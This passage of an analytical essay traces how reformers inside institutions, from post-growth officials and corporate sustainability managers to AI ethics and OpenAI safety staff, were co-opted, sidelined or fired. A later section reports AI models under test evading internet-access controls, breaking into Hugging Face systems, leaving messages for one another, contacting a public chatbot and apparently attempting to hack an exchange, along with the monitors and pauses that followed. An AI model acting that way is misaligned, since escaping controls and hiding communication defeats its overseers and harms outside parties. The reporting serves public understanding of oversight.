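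Making the law stronger might not make it last longer. Two academics reminded the Senedd committee that Israel had a commissioner for future generations who could delay legislation, and abolished the post after a single term. The New Zealand Treasury likewise predicted that strict wellbeing duties might not last. Yet New Zealand's duties were weak, and Parliament still repealed them. In 2018 many people who commented on the New Zealand proposal had said that it needed support from both main parties to last, and the repeal suggests they were right.

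A government can also weaken a law without repealing it. Australia's Howard government did this in the 1990s by cutting budgets and leaving a post unfilled. Welsh ministers fund the commissioner's office, so they could do the same. The Senedd committee wants the next government to consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner, and letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. If these changes pass, ministers will find it harder to weaken the office by cutting its funding, and the office will be better able to challenge them. The committee also asked for a review of the whole Act by June 2027.

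The officials' claim is therefore partly right. Programmes that depended on a patron were fragile, even when the patron's party stayed in office. Programmes with a basis in law lasted longer, and the Welsh law kept a public official in place to argue for the interests of future generations. But neither law made a government put wellbeing ahead of growth when the two conflicted, and the Welsh Act, which remains in force, never required that.

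### Beyond Growth in the European Parliament

The post-growth movement's most prominent appearance inside an institution was the Beyond Growth conference, which the European Parliament hosted in Brussels from 15 to 17 May 2023. The conference was not attached to a programme. Over 4,000 people took part, according to the Green European Foundation, one of more than 60 partner organisations. Members of the European Parliament from five political groups organised it. According to Olive Network, their goals included questioning growth as a policy aim and creating "real policy impact" with new proposals.

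Critics of growth spoke freely in the European Parliament's main chamber, to an audience that largely agreed with them. According to the post-growth scholar Seán Fearon, who attended, the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, opened the conference by saying that Europe's climate goals were about growth, and not only about "going green for green's sake". At a session on replacing GDP, two post-growth panellists had to wait while speakers from the European Commission, the European Central Bank and other bodies explained that they would keep some measure of national income among their indicators.

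Fearon thought the conference might be the first step in the cooptation of post-growth ideas. He asked why else commissioners would come to a degrowth conference to argue for growth. But Members of the Parliament had invited them, and they may have come to express their disagreement. Fearon made a better argument when he noted that there was much discussion of how to influence the Commission and much less about winning over trade unions and working-class communities, who could give the movement political power of its own. Spending time on a prestigious platform could seriously harm a movement if it came to replace that work.

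Speakers wanted the EU to replace its Stability and Growth Pact, the rules that limit governments' deficits and debts, with a "Sustainability and Wellbeing Pact". The EU rewrote the rules in 2024 but kept the name and the limits of 3 percent of GDP for deficits and 60 percent for debt. The Commission that took office later that year made competitiveness its main economic theme. BSR's *A Credible Future beyond Growth*, written by people who had attended, had already concluded that EU policies were not fit for post-growth thinking and that lobbying was holding it back.

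At least for 2023, "refusal" describes the movement's treatment better than "cooptation" as defined here. The speakers did not soften their demand in return for the invitation, and the officials rejected that demand from the same stage. Gamson's tests would still class the outcome as cooptation, because the movement won a degree of acceptance but no new advantage on the fiscal rules.

The later history is more ambiguous. In December 2025 campaigners, officials and members of the European Parliament met again in Brussels, this time to discuss how to bring post-growth policies into the EU's 2028–2034 budget and its plans on poverty, fairness between generations and social rights (Green European Journal, 2025). The journal took the meeting as a sign that a fringe opinion was moving up the agenda. A binding commitment in the budget would be a real advance. But the EU could add a few post-growth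 measures to an anti-poverty strategy and still pursue growth, which would have been harder under a new fiscal pact.

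## Sustainability and AI ethics staff inside companies

Between 2005 and 2015, climate change became a central issue in Australian politics, and several large companies promised to lead the response. Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg, two Australian management professors, followed five of them through that decade, one each in banking, manufacturing, insurance, media and energy. All five prominently publicised their climate work. Wright and Nyberg report in their summary of the study, *We can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change* (LSE Business Review, 2018), that all five drifted back to ordinary business concerns.

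### From climate leadership to business as usual

Wright and Nyberg divide this drift into three phases. In the first, which they call framing, senior executives presented climate change as a business issue that their companies could help to solve. They spoke of innovation, opportunity and leadership, and avoided talk of regulation or sacrifice. The global sustainability manager at a huge industrial conglomerate said the company was "eliminating the false choice between great economics and the environment". This language already left out some possible responses, such as selling less of a profitable product.

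In the second phase, localising, managers put the promises into practice. They cut energy use, launched "green" products and argued publicly for climate action. They also developed internal measures to show that this work was worth paying for, including money saved on energy, sales of the new products and employee satisfaction.

Other managers, shareholders, politicians and the media kept criticising the programmes, and in the third phase, normalising, the companies wound them back. Some had falling profits or a new chief executive who wanted to go "back to basics". Others saw new opportunities in fossil fuels, or lost a reason to act when Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014. Climate work, which a senior manager at an insurer said had been "a nice thing to have in good times", also disappeared into vaguer programmes on "sustainability" and "resilience".

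In Coy and Hedeen's last stage of cooptation, the courts made mediation a permanent routine, whereas these companies kept climate work only while it seemed to suit the business. But all five had made unusually public promises, so they had more to retreat from than most, and they worked in a country that reversed its climate policy. Winding back a programme also doesn't undo everything it achieved, since an office with efficient lighting goes on using less power.

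### How sustainability managers lived with the conflict

In an earlier study, *Hippies on the Third Floor* (2012), Wright, Nyberg and David Grant interviewed sustainability managers and consultants about how they reconciled their work with their beliefs. They found that interviewees moved between three identities. As a "green change agent", a manager promoted better environmental practice within the company. As a "rational manager", she talked about costs and profits like any other executive. As a "committed activist", she cared about the climate whatever it meant for the company. The interviewees connected these identities by telling stories about their lives, such as a sudden realisation about the environment or sacrifices they had made for it.

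These managers resemble the tempered radicals that Meyerson and Scully described, and they complicate Michels's prediction that officials come to identify their cause with their employer. A manager can still see herself as an activist while arguing only from profit at work. That may protect her convictions, but it also suits the company, which gets a committed employee who seldom presses the part of her case that would cost it most. The interviews can't show whether she would have achieved more by speaking plainly.

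*Challenging the saga of corporate climate champions*, a review of Wright and Nyberg's later book on companies and climate change, treats the presence of campaign groups' representatives in fossil-fuel companies as a sign of "the incorporation of adversaries". Their presence alone doesn't show what happened to the groups' demands.

### Degrowth advocates in companies

Most sustainability managers want their companies to pollute less while continuing to grow. *Corporate-degrowth Intrapreneurship* (Wilkins, 2024), a manuscript that became a book chapter in 2025, considers employees who instead want to move their company away from growth and maximizing profit. Wilkins calls them intrapreneurs, a business term for people who develop new ideas inside a firm as an entrepreneur would outside one. She advises post-growth businesses and wants researchers to work with such employees.

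Wilkins did not interview any such employees, so her chapter can't show how many exist or how they fare. She searched a database of scholarly publications and found 1,331 items on degrowth, 511 of them classed as business and economics. She sorted these by company function using keywords. Strategy matched 86 items, but the management of business sustainability matched only ten. The method was crude, since the word "people" in an abstract was enough to put a paper under human resources. Still, Wilkins found little in this literature that an employee could act on, and she suspects that the degrowth movement lacks confidence in reforming companies from within.

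Part of the movement fears that companies will take over its agenda and dilute it. Wilkins thinks this fear is justified, because corporate sustainability exists to fit environmental concerns into capitalism. She cites a 2023 finding that only 81 of nearly 10,000 companies with climate commitments had credible plans to meet them.

Wilkins's most useful point is about how advocates word their questions. An employee might ask, "How does degrowth align with firms' overall strategic goals, including profitability?" Wilkins says that this question already "co-opts degrowth into corporations", because it makes profit the standard that degrowth has to meet. She would rather ask how degrowth principles could move a company's strategy away from profit. Yet even Wilkins, who sees the danger clearly, finds it hard to address companies without offering them an advantage. She argues that those which prepare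 early for degrowth could win loyal customers and adapt more easily, and that its advocates need the support of chief financial officers.

Wilkins cites the clothing firm Patagonia as a company that has gone further. In 2022 its owners transferred their voting shares to a trust and the rest to an environmental non-profit. She notes that the former owners control the trust and that the business still sells clothes to affluent people for profit. The transfer was still a real sacrifice, but only the owners could make it, and an employee could at most have proposed it.

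### Ethics owners in technology companies

AI ethics staff are the nearest precedent for AI safety staff. They study problems such as biased or invasive systems, while safety staff also worry about losing control of very capable ones. But both often work for companies that want to release products quickly, and both may have to argue for delay. Most technology companies began to take up AI ethics work, often called responsible AI, in 2018, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026).

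*Owning Ethics* (2019), an early account by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, draws on interviews with people in Silicon Valley whom they called "ethics owners". In a technology company, the owner of a task is responsible for getting it done, even if other teams do most of the work. An ethics owner therefore had to answer for decisions she did not make. She also had to turn outside criticism of the company into procedures its engineers would follow.

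The three researchers thought that certain beliefs shaped what ethics owners could achieve. One was meritocracy, the idea that the company's own talented staff were the right people to solve its ethical problems, which gave outsiders who might be harmed little part in the discussion. Another was technological solutionism, the idea that ethical problems have technical fixes, which favoured checklists and software tools. The last was market fundamentalism, the idea that a company could act on an ethical concern only as far as the market allowed. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software developers, sums this up as "market success trumps ethics".

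For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found a gap between companies' promises and their actions, which three features of the work sustained.

- **Launches.** Companies organised their work around releasing products, and a product team that stopped to deal with an ethical problem could miss its date. The ethics workers usually had to persuade the team, because they could not order it to wait.
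- **Metrics.** Teams earned rewards for meeting numerical targets. An increase in users is easy to count, but a harm that never happened is not.
- **Reorganisations.** Without formal authority, ethics workers depended on colleagues who knew and trusted them. Companies often rearranged their teams, and the workers then had to start again with new people.

Staff therefore took a personal risk whenever they raised a problem. They could get a reputation for slowing others down, and Ali and colleagues found the risk greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. If a company had given someone a formal right to stop a launch, objecting would have been part of that person's job.

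Both studies cover the years before hundreds of millions of people had access to AI chatbots, but later research has similar findings. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI in industry, published up to August 2025. Practitioners had become more aware of the subject, the work was more routine, and companies had adopted more guidelines and software tools. But staff often still lacked training and support from their organisations. Most of the evidence is testimony, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Few participants were from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, so their criticism is harder to dismiss as an outsider's prejudice.

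*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) adds that leaders often push back against employees who argue for more responsible technology. It also reports earlier findings that teams often fill in ethics documents only to comply with a rule, and that fairness tests can become something done for show.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compared four organisations and found public commitments, ethics initiatives and governance frameworks at all of them. But ethics was more visible than powerful, and had limited authority over strategic decisions when competition was intense. Four cases can't establish how common this is, but they are evidence against the assumption that giving ethics a formal place in a company always makes it more effective. In Gamson's terms, ethics staff at these organisations had won acceptance but few new advantages.

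### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Google had gained credibility from employing Timnit Gebru. In 2018, before she joined the company, she and Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial systems for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. She and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2019 they and several colleagues proposed model cards, short documents describing what an AI model is for and how well it works for different groups. Many AI companies adopted them. The cards were a real improvement, though a company can publish one without changing or delaying the model.

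The conflict came in late 2020 over the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru and Mitchell wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper argued that ever larger language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training text and could mislead people by producing fluent writing without understanding it. Google already used language models in its search engine and was building bigger ones.

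Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if the company would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed a group of colleagues, saying that Google's diversity efforts were achieving nothing and that her colleagues should stop writing documents about those efforts. On 2 December Google told her that it was accepting her resignation immediately and that parts of her email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

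Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, though the company required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule, and other researchers said reviewers had usually checked papers for confidential information, not for quality. Later that month Reuters reported that Google had added a special review for sensitive topics and had asked authors in at least three cases not to portray its technology negatively. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the distress her departure had caused but did not say the company had been wrong to end her employment.

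Mitchell protested publicly and used a script to search her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she was trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and to speak up about Gebru's dismissal.

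The two accounts differ most on whether Gebru resigned and on why Google objected to the paper, but they agree that Google could decide what happened to it. A company may reasonably check research that carries its name, but here Google was judging criticism of a technology it was investing in heavily, and Gebru could not find out who had made the judgement. Cooptation better describes the earlier years, when Google benefited from the two researchers' reputations and accepted work that didn't threaten its plans. The departures were not cooptation, because Google lost much of the credibility it had gained from the researchers. A few months after firing Mitchell, Google said it would double its responsible AI staff to about 200. The larger team may have done a great deal of good, but having more staff did not necessarily mean it could object to the next large model.

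The technology newsletter *Platformer* reported that Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in 2023, after cutting it from about 30 people in 2020 to roughly seven. In a recorded meeting in October 2022, an executive told the team that company leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased its overall spending on such work. OpenAI later dissolved safety teams of its own.

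### How the business case decides which concerns count

Sustainability managers and AI ethics staff have often relied on the business case, the argument that doing the right thing will make or save money. It helps because an employee without authority has to give her superiors a reason they already accept. It can produce real improvements, as it did for the gay employees who used it to win partner benefits. But a company that accepts one concern because addressing it is profitable can use the same standard to reject others.

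An ethics worker might find that a product for transcribing phone calls misunderstands people with certain accents and lets employers monitor their staff minute by minute. She can argue that fixing the transcription will bring in customers. The monitoring harms staff, who don't buy the product, and the employers who do buy it may like the feature. If she has always argued from profit, the company will fix the transcription and keep the monitoring, without anyone having to say that privacy is unimportant. After a few such decisions, she may stop raising problems like the monitoring.

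The standard also makes earlier successes easy to reverse. The Australian companies had measured the value of their climate work in savings and sales, and executives could cancel it when the figures no longer looked good enough. A manager who then said that the climate mattered regardless of profit would be giving a reason she had left out when she asked for the money, and her colleagues could fairly say that they had never agreed to it.

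The business case is much more exact than the post-growth officials' talk of "wellbeing". Executives may fully understand that they agreed to protect the climate or treat users fairly only as long as it helped the company. A reformer in a company may therefore need to worry less about being misinterpreted than about what she conceded by adopting the executives' language.

The argument that a reform will be profitable has its uses. The companies Wright and Nyberg studied did save energy, and an ethics worker can protect many users by showing that a fix will make money. But the argument works badly when an employee wants the company to sell less, or to wait while a rival goes ahead. In those cases she could state her other reasons from the beginning, even if she puts the financial ones first.

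People outside a company can also change what is profitable. Australia's carbon price made cutting emissions more valuable to companies until its repeal. Wright and Nyberg conclude that governments should regulate fossil fuel extraction and use instead of relying on companies. Deng and colleagues also want rules that require substantive accountability, not just correct procedure, and suggest that companies will build up their responsible AI work if they expect regulation.

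Employees can also make refusal harder for a company that needs them. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes how 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the American military. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Belfield attributes such successes to a shared culture among AI researchers and the shortage of people with their skills. Protests that year against technology companies' work for American immigration agencies had less clear results.

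The staff who opposed Maven had more power together than an ethics owner has alone, because Google could not easily replace them. But two employees organising against another Google project, a censored search engine for China, warned that staff could not keep fighting one project at a time, which they called "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles.

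## Safety staff at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team called Superalignment. The team had four years to find out how to align AI systems much more intelligent than humans, meaning how to make them behave as people intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher formerly at DeepMind. Because OpenAI specified an amount of computing power, its promise was easier to check than the vague ones companies often make to their ethics staff.

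### A fifth of the computing power

The number mattered because Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run a great many copies of it. That would take a lot of specialised chips, which the teams building products also wanted.

The team did produce research, including a December 2023 paper in which Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on answers from a much weaker model, many of which were wrong. The experiment imitated people trying to supervise a system smarter than they are. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model, though not as well as when it was trained on correct answers.

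In May 2024 *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything near the promised share. Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI never published figures that could settle whether this was true, but Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, since it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and the company kept buying more.

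In November 2023 Sutskever, a leader of OpenAI's safety team, joined the board members who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back, and he returned within five days. The staff clearly had power over the company, but nearly all of them used it to restore the man Sutskever had voted to remove. Sutskever left on 14 May 2024 and Leike resigned within hours. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining members into its other research groups, which it said would integrate their work more deeply.

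Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that OpenAI should have devoted much more of its effort to preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

Superalignment comes close to a plain case of cooptation. Its leaders needed computing power. OpenAI gave them a team and a public announcement but kept most of the chips for other work. The announcement made the company look responsible and presumably helped it recruit. Critics call this safetywashing, using safety work or language to look responsible without changing conduct. The term fits the pledge of computing power better than the team, whose research was real. Post-growth officials often softened their demands before voicing them,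 whereas Leike asked for what he wanted and OpenAI agreed but did not provide it.

### Mission Alignment and other teams that closed

In September 2024 Altman announced another team, Mission Alignment, under the researcher Joshua Achiam. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's job was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

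OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team in early 2026 and moved the seven members to other jobs, the company confirmed to Ropek (2026) for *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. OpenAI called the change routine and said the members would do similar work elsewhere, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that Josh Achiam, who became "chief futurist", said the team's research was "wrapping up".

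This closure is weaker evidence against OpenAI than the end of Superalignment. The team was tiny, its purpose was partly to remind colleagues of the mission, and its leader did not complain that the company had broken a promise. But it was the third such team to close in two years. AGI Readiness, which studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI, closed in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Achiam told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving too, after nearly nine years. AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) reports that he did not attribute his departure to any one incident and planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs.

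The heads of safety systems and of ethics also left that summer, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a *Wired* report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation. Reorganisations had also weakened the AI ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed.

Other disputes were about products. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in February 2026 over plans to show advertisements in ChatGPT. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she argued that users had confided medical fears and relationship problems to the chatbot, and that an advertising business built on this material would give OpenAI a reason to influence them. In January, OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company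 said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false" (CNN, 2026), and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

### What departing staff had to sign

Until May 2024, the silence of former OpenAI employees was poor evidence that they were content. The company paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. When an employee left, OpenAI gave her an agreement that forbade her to criticise the company for the rest of her life or to reveal that the agreement existed. If she didn't sign within sixty days, she could lose units she had already earned. Even if she kept them, she could cash them in only at sales that OpenAI organised, and the company could exclude her from those sales.

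Michels's theory and the case of the printers' union both suggest that people speak more freely when they can afford to leave. Safety researchers' rare skills can get them other well-paid work, so they should be unusually free to speak. The agreement removed much of this freedom by putting past earnings at risk as well as future ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and left in April 2024, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

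Kelsey Piper described the terms in *Vox* on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's units, that the clause should never have existed and that he had not known about it. *Vox* then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers, some of them signed by Altman. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units and released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. Insiders had already objected privately, but OpenAI made these changes only once the terms were public. The concession was small, since it did not delay any model.

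### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles.

1. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money people have earned.
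2. Staff should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Current and former staff should be free to raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. A company should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not protect them, because it mostly covers reports of illegal acts and much of what worried them was legal. Legislators have since closed part of this gap.

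| | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem |
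| **European Union** | Workers, former workers and contractors | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| **US federal law** | People who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors | The Commission |

California's law took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell them what happens to their reports. European whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, but it is unclear how much it would help a researcher employed in San Francisco. A federal bill introduced in 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would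 protect staff who report dangers to public safety even if the company had broken no law. Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

These laws largely grant the second of the four requests but mostly leave out the third and fourth. California's AI law protects an employee who tells the Attorney General about a dangerous model, but not one who gives the same information to a journalist or an outside researcher.

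Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Google had given a similar reason for dismissing Margaret Mitchell. Even a sincere charge of this kind can frighten people into silence, because anyone who wants to prove that a model is dangerous will need confidential material. The three warned of a "chilling" effect on colleagues (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026). By the end of the month, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers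 and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026).

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its safety staff had seldom been able to obtain such a step by asking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in August while researchers tested smaller ones.

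The company also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would take roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The 20 percent it had promised Superalignment was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured. Three years earlier, Leike's team had struggled to get computing power for problems that were still mostly hypothetical, but after the breach the company was willing to devote a lot of it to safeguards.

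The new controls soon failed when, on 20 September, a model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). It said training would stay paused until it had confirmed that its fix worked and tested the system further. It had also decided that month not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

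On 28 September OpenAI proposed a more lasting change. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star", so it was not claiming to have them yet.

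By November OpenAI had introduced early safety cases and two reviews that a model must pass, one before OpenAI's own staff can use it and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI made some concession on its core aim by delaying both the training and the release of better models. But the first pause lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI set its own conditions for ending the second. It can also relax rules it wrote for itself. The three fired researchers feared that it might go back on a recent safety commitment, which the company denied. While OpenAI was strengthening its own rules, it was also trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, according to a New York legislator quoted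 in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### What brought the pauses about

OpenAI attributed the first pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that its coming Astra model might have critical abilities in cyberattack. It told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The breach seems to have mattered more at first, because OpenAI began stopping work straight after tracing the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, but did not conclude that Astra might have critical abilities until 7 August. Concern about Astra can better explain why the restrictions continued.

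Warnings from staff had not been enough. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that an internal team had seen models reaching the internet without permission, and leaving messages for one another, as early as late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these observations were, and testing resumed. The company has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. These rules could prove more valuable than the pauses, because they give staff a formal way to interrupt work, which the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study lacked.

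Outside pressure probably influenced what OpenAI disclosed more than its decision to stop. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter private. Much of the pressure from Congress came later. The two-week pause had already begun by 10 August, when *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) described lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. In September another, Transluce, found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange, a few days before OpenAI published its account of the second escape.

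Outsiders could do this only because OpenAI did not control all the evidence. Nolan argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that people outside a lab usually hear of a safety incident only if the lab chooses to disclose it.

Safety staff still made some difference. To remedy the breach, OpenAI extended a method its researchers had already developed, in which automated monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI had used such monitors on other projects but not on the tests that led to the breach. It calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni, two of the researchers it fired in October, had led a 2025 paper that urged labs to preserve this kind of monitoring.

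Employee pressure may also have made leaders more willing to stop, since the "Pacing the Frontier" statement by AI staff appeared in the same month as the breach, but the published record doesn't show this. More likely, safety staff had prepared much of the response and the company agreed to pay for it because of the breach. Post-growth officials likewise named crises among the things that helped them most. Crises are an uncomfortable way for AI safety to make progress, because the staff are trying to prevent irreversible accidents. In November, after the new rules, *Axios* reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic still doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models.

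### Resignation letters as cover letters

The journalist Jacob Silverman has charged that AI safety researchers' resignation letters serve as cover letters for the next lab. The charge is easy to believe, because a letter about the dangers of AI suggests to other employers that its writer is principled and has worked on very powerful systems. A rival lab may also be glad to hire someone who has just called its competitor reckless.

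Leike's case supports the charge. He published his criticism of OpenAI on 17 May 2024 and announced on 28 May that he was joining Anthropic to continue much the same research. But he was already among the best-known people in his field and had little need of a letter to get a job.

Most of the other prominent critics did not go to another lab. Kokotajlo founded a non-profit that forecasts AI development. Brundage, who wrote when he left that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, started a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left before any of his equity had vested, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he said he was leaving the industry.

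Some of the most successful moves followed friendly letters. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over Leike's responsibilities, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and said that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving. Sutskever praised OpenAI's leaders when he left, and within four months his new lab, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $1 billion. These few famous cases can't show what is typical, because most people who leave never publish a letter. But they give little reason to think that an angry letter is the best way to move to another lab.

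Critics can profit in other ways. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner from the Superalignment team in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He then became famous for a long essay predicting superintelligence within the decade and started an investment fund that bets on AI. His warnings may have been sincere, but they also attracted investors.

Silverman's charge is more persuasive about what the next lab gains than about why people write the letters. When Leike moved to Anthropic, the company gained an excellent researcher and an implied endorsement from someone who had just publicly criticized its main rival. If Anthropic used both to make its models safer, his move helped the cause he had resigned over. The move also strengthened a company competing with OpenAI to build more capable AI.

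## Safety advocates at Anthropic

Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and several colleagues had quit OpenAI to found in 2021. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), Anthropic has long presented itself as more responsible and safety-minded than the other leading AI companies. Amodei, its chief executive, was himself a safety advocate, so the others did not have to win him over. But they still had to raise money, attract customers and keep up with OpenAI. Michels would have expected them to grow protective of the company and less willing to risk it for its founding purpose.

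### The case for building what they feared

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he started Anthropic. He had decided that the danger from AI depended on the choices of the people who built it and the societies that governed it. Many organisations could build powerful AI, so it mattered a great deal how they did it. He reasoned that a company that built it carefully could make everyone's models safer as well as its own.

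Amodei calls the way Anthropic is supposed to influence other companies the "Race to the Top". If Anthropic publishes a safety technique, other companies can use it. If talented researchers choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, its rivals have a reason to copy that practice. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and he says rivals almost always take more interest after a few recruits have done so. In 2023 Anthropic also argued that researchers need to work with frontier models to develop new ways of reducing the risk from AI.

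Amodei admits that this involves a tension, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. His argument is hard to limit, because almost anything that helps Anthropic sell more or train better models also increases its influence, so its leaders can count it as a gain for safety. They could sincerely approve every new model on these grounds. Amodei does say that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

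Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought it had promised to stay behind the frontier, though many employees dispute that it broke any such promise. The company now advances the frontier. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

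### The promise to pause

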